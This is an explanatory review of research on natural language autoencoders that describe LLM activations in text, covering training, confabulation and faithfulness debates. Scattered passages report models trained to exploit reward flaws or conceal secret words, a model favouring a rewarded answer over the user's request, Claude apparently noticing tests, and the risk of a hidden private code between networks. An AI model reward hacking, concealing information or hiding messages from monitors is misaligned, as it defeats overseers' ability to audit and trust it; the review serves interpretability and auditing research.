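A sentence can describe an unfamiliar concept without introducing a new word. For example, "a large grey animal in blue water" doesn't need a place in a taxonomy or a new embedding. Some recent methods therefore drop the fixed vocabulary and have a language model describe an activation in free text. But a language model can write a convincing description that doesn't match the activation, so researchers need a way to check it.

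*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) presents the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that checks a description of an activation by trying to rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at the AI company Anthropic and applied it to Claude models. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

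### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation, with the activation itself inserted where the embedding of one token would normally go. It writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only these paragraphs and outputs a list of numbers, which is its guess at the original activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the guess and the original:

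$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2$$

where *h* is the activation, scaled to length 1, *z* is the text, and *ĥ(z)* is the rebuilt activation. A sparse autoencoder works the same way, except that it has a list of numbered features in place of the text.

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that made the reconstructor's errors smaller.

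This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at random points and lists what a language model would need to track to predict the next words. The verbalizer then learns to write this list from the activation at the break, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting from how it wrote after the warm start.

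One snippet, about a purge at the Korean royal court, breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's list mentions the formal style of a chronicle and the need to finish the word "Joseon". Claude is guessing from the text alone, since it is not given the activation. The NLA therefore begins by imitating another model's guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

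They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), each error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08, so the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. Real NLAs typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

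### What the descriptions revealed

The descriptions also became more informative. The researchers ran five tests on three Claude models, using cases where they knew some of what the activation should contain, and scores rose along with the FVE. Some gains were small, such as the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 going from 83% to 86% on one classification test. The tests show that training improves the descriptions, but they don't show that the descriptions are needed, because a language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five.

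The two halves of an NLA could develop a private code hidden in normal-looking English. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor must have relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

The researchers also edited descriptions to change what the model did. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked only about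 half the time.

The most useful results came from audits. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and in one case before the only obvious cue in the prompt, the word "vodka". This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

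Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports a harder test, in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motivation of a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

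NLAs can also describe the difference between two activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compared models trained to conceal a secret word with the original models, and recovered the word for most of the trained models.

### Invented details

The description of the rabbit couplet also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which wasn't in the prompt. Researchers call such inventions confabulations. For a text about Korean historical records, another description named a source the text never mentioned, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They therefore read descriptions for themes and don't rely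 on single claims.

Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the effect was noisy. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though one might expect this effect to reduce it.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs on three open models and found that an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. They also tested four NLAs Anthropic had released. Another language model, given only an NLA's description, picked the text's true continuation from ten options 97% to 99% of the time. Yet the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. This measure may be too harsh, because a correct claim about what the model expects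 next could count as unsupported.

One source text gave the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text gave someone's real name, but included the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". These names may still help the reconstructor if they show that the activation comes from a sentence about a name.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment that directly tested whether training for reconstruction makes the text more accurate. Researchers gave one NLA a warm start on deliberately implausible descriptions, then trained it as usual. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. According to Lek and colleagues, plausibility fell during training even after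 a normal warm start. The warm start therefore affects the content of an NLA's descriptions as well as their style, and training the NLA to reconstruct well doesn't correct a bad warm start.

### Rewarding partial information

Lek and colleagues argue that the usual objective ignores some useful information because the reconstructor has to make a single guess. If both the activation and the guess *u* have length 1, the smallest possible average error is

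$$\min_{\|u\|=1}\mathbb{E}\big[\|h-u\|^2\mid z\big]=2-2\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[h\mid z]\big\|$$

so it depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the average of right and left is zero, so the error is 2, the same as with no description at all. The verbalizer gets no credit for a true and informative statement.

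Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" settles which one it is, and the verbalizer gets credit. Training repeats this at many levels of noise. The table compares the two methods:

| Model | Unsupported claims: NLA | Unsupported claims: Flow-NLA | Questions about the text answered correctly: NLA | Questions about the text answered correctly: Flow-NLA |
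|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims while conveying about as much about the text, but it was worse at predicting the responses of two of the three models. Most of its claims were still unsupported, and the new objective doesn't reward truth directly either. The four-directions example explains why descriptions might become more informative, but not why they became more accurate.

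### Longer training and auditing

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested NLAs on tasks that resemble audits. In one, the model Qwen3-8B had to identify a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. For nearly all of 32 ways of asking, it did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations probably contained information that the model doesn't report when asked. However, the verbalizer is also a language model, so it may have worked out some of the answers itself.

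Every score rose sharply in the first 100 training steps, but some later fell. Descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training may replace information that helps an auditor with information that helps the reconstructor. Other scores, such as the recovery of a secret word, kept rising for most of training.

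They also tried rewarding accuracy by having another model check the claims. Using this reward throughout training made the text vague. For an announcement of a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA wrongly named UC Berkeley, while the one trained with the reward throughout described an academic event in a "likely university setting". Adding the reward only for 50 steps at the end of training made the claims considerably more accurate and slightly vaguer.

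### The argument that NLAs identify without explaining

Better accuracy about the text wouldn't settle whether a description is right about the model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction can't settle it either. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A description of an activation is faithful if the role it gives the activation is the role the activation actually plays in producing the output.
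2. The reconstruction score measures only how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
3. A description can contain enough to rebuild an activation while being silent or wrong about its role.
4. Therefore, a good reconstruction score doesn't show that the description is faithful.

They imagine an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the reconstructor would do equally well without the clause about softening bad news, and might do equally well if that clause falsely stated that the model was estimating the reader's social class.

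The premise about faithfulness defines it as faithfulness to the model's computation, and the premise about the score is true by definition, so the argument depends on whether a description can identify an activation while misstating its role. Denamganaï proves a general version of the claim that it can. Suppose a verbalizer swaps "whale" and "shark" wherever they occur, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. The reconstructions and their scores stay the same, so no reconstruction score can rule out such a swap, but a person who reads the descriptions will be wrong about both animals.

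The proof shows only what is possible. A wholesale swap is unlikely because the warm start is in ordinary English and the penalty keeps the verbalizer close to it. Denamganaï accepts that reconstruction and truth may go together in the NLAs that people actually train. But the experiment with implausible descriptions shows that one can occur without the other in practice.

The best evidence that the descriptions are faithful comes from editing them. In one experiment, a snippet of code in the prompt rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and used the difference between the two versions to steer the model. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. The result was fragile, and they couldn't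 reproduce it through the public version of the model.

Šekrst and Geld correctly reply that the steering, not the reconstruction score, tested the description here. This does not undermine their conclusion. They also doubt that the experiment reveals a belief about rewards, because the edit may have acted like an extra instruction in the prompt.

Šekrst and Geld are less convincing when they claim that independent checks are unavailable where people most need them, such as for hidden goals. Descriptions of Claude's activations suggested that it believed it was being tested in 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. Nobody can observe whether the model had that belief, and as Šekrst and Geld point out, the activations might reflect only the artificial style of the test. But researchers can steer the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.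 Šekrst and Geld recommend this check themselves, and it doesn't require knowing the model's true goal.

### Telling true descriptions from nearly true ones

Researchers can also measure whether real descriptions identify without explaining. Denamganaï had a language model write a true account of a conversation, then create false rivals by changing one or two details, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Readers given different evidence had to rank the true account above the rivals. As in Mayne and colleagues' test, the gain is the share of the possible improvement that the evidence produces, but here the baseline is unrelated evidence.

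A language model acting as the reader gained 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B when given NLA descriptions, and 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself. The descriptions were still good enough to identify which of several conversations an account came from. A reconstructor from a different NLA worked as well on the Qwen descriptions as their own did, so a private code doesn't explain the failure. For Gemma, the NLA's own reconstructor did better in some tests, so some of the NLA's words may convey more to its reconstructor than to an outsider, somewhat like the machine-only synonym "lack".

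These rivals differed only in facts about the conversation, which anyone could check by reading it. So Denamganaï also tested a fact about the model's processing, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing had seen little progress on a similar task and suggested that activations may contain little information of this kind. The probe's success is evidence against that suggestion, although Denamganaï used different models and a different task.

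*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of naturally occurring behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b". A predictor judging whether edits like this would change the model's behaviour did no better with NLA descriptions than with the conversation alone. The descriptions almost always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that the first caused the second for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

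The NLAs' failure to help is close to what Šekrst and Geld would predict, but sparse autoencoders and models trained to answer questions about activations didn't help either. The predictor was also a strong language model that had already read the conversation, so any tool had less to add.

Šekrst and Geld propose listing the parts of a description that identify an activation separately from the parts that state its role, and marking each role as a hypothesis until an intervention supports it. Suppose an NLA describes a language model's activation for "dolphin" as "a sea animal, which the model treats as a fish". A researcher could change "fish" to "mammal" and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction hardly changes, the reconstruction score is not evidence for the word "fish". If it changes more, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the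 two reconstructions and check whether its output stops including the claim that dolphins have gills.
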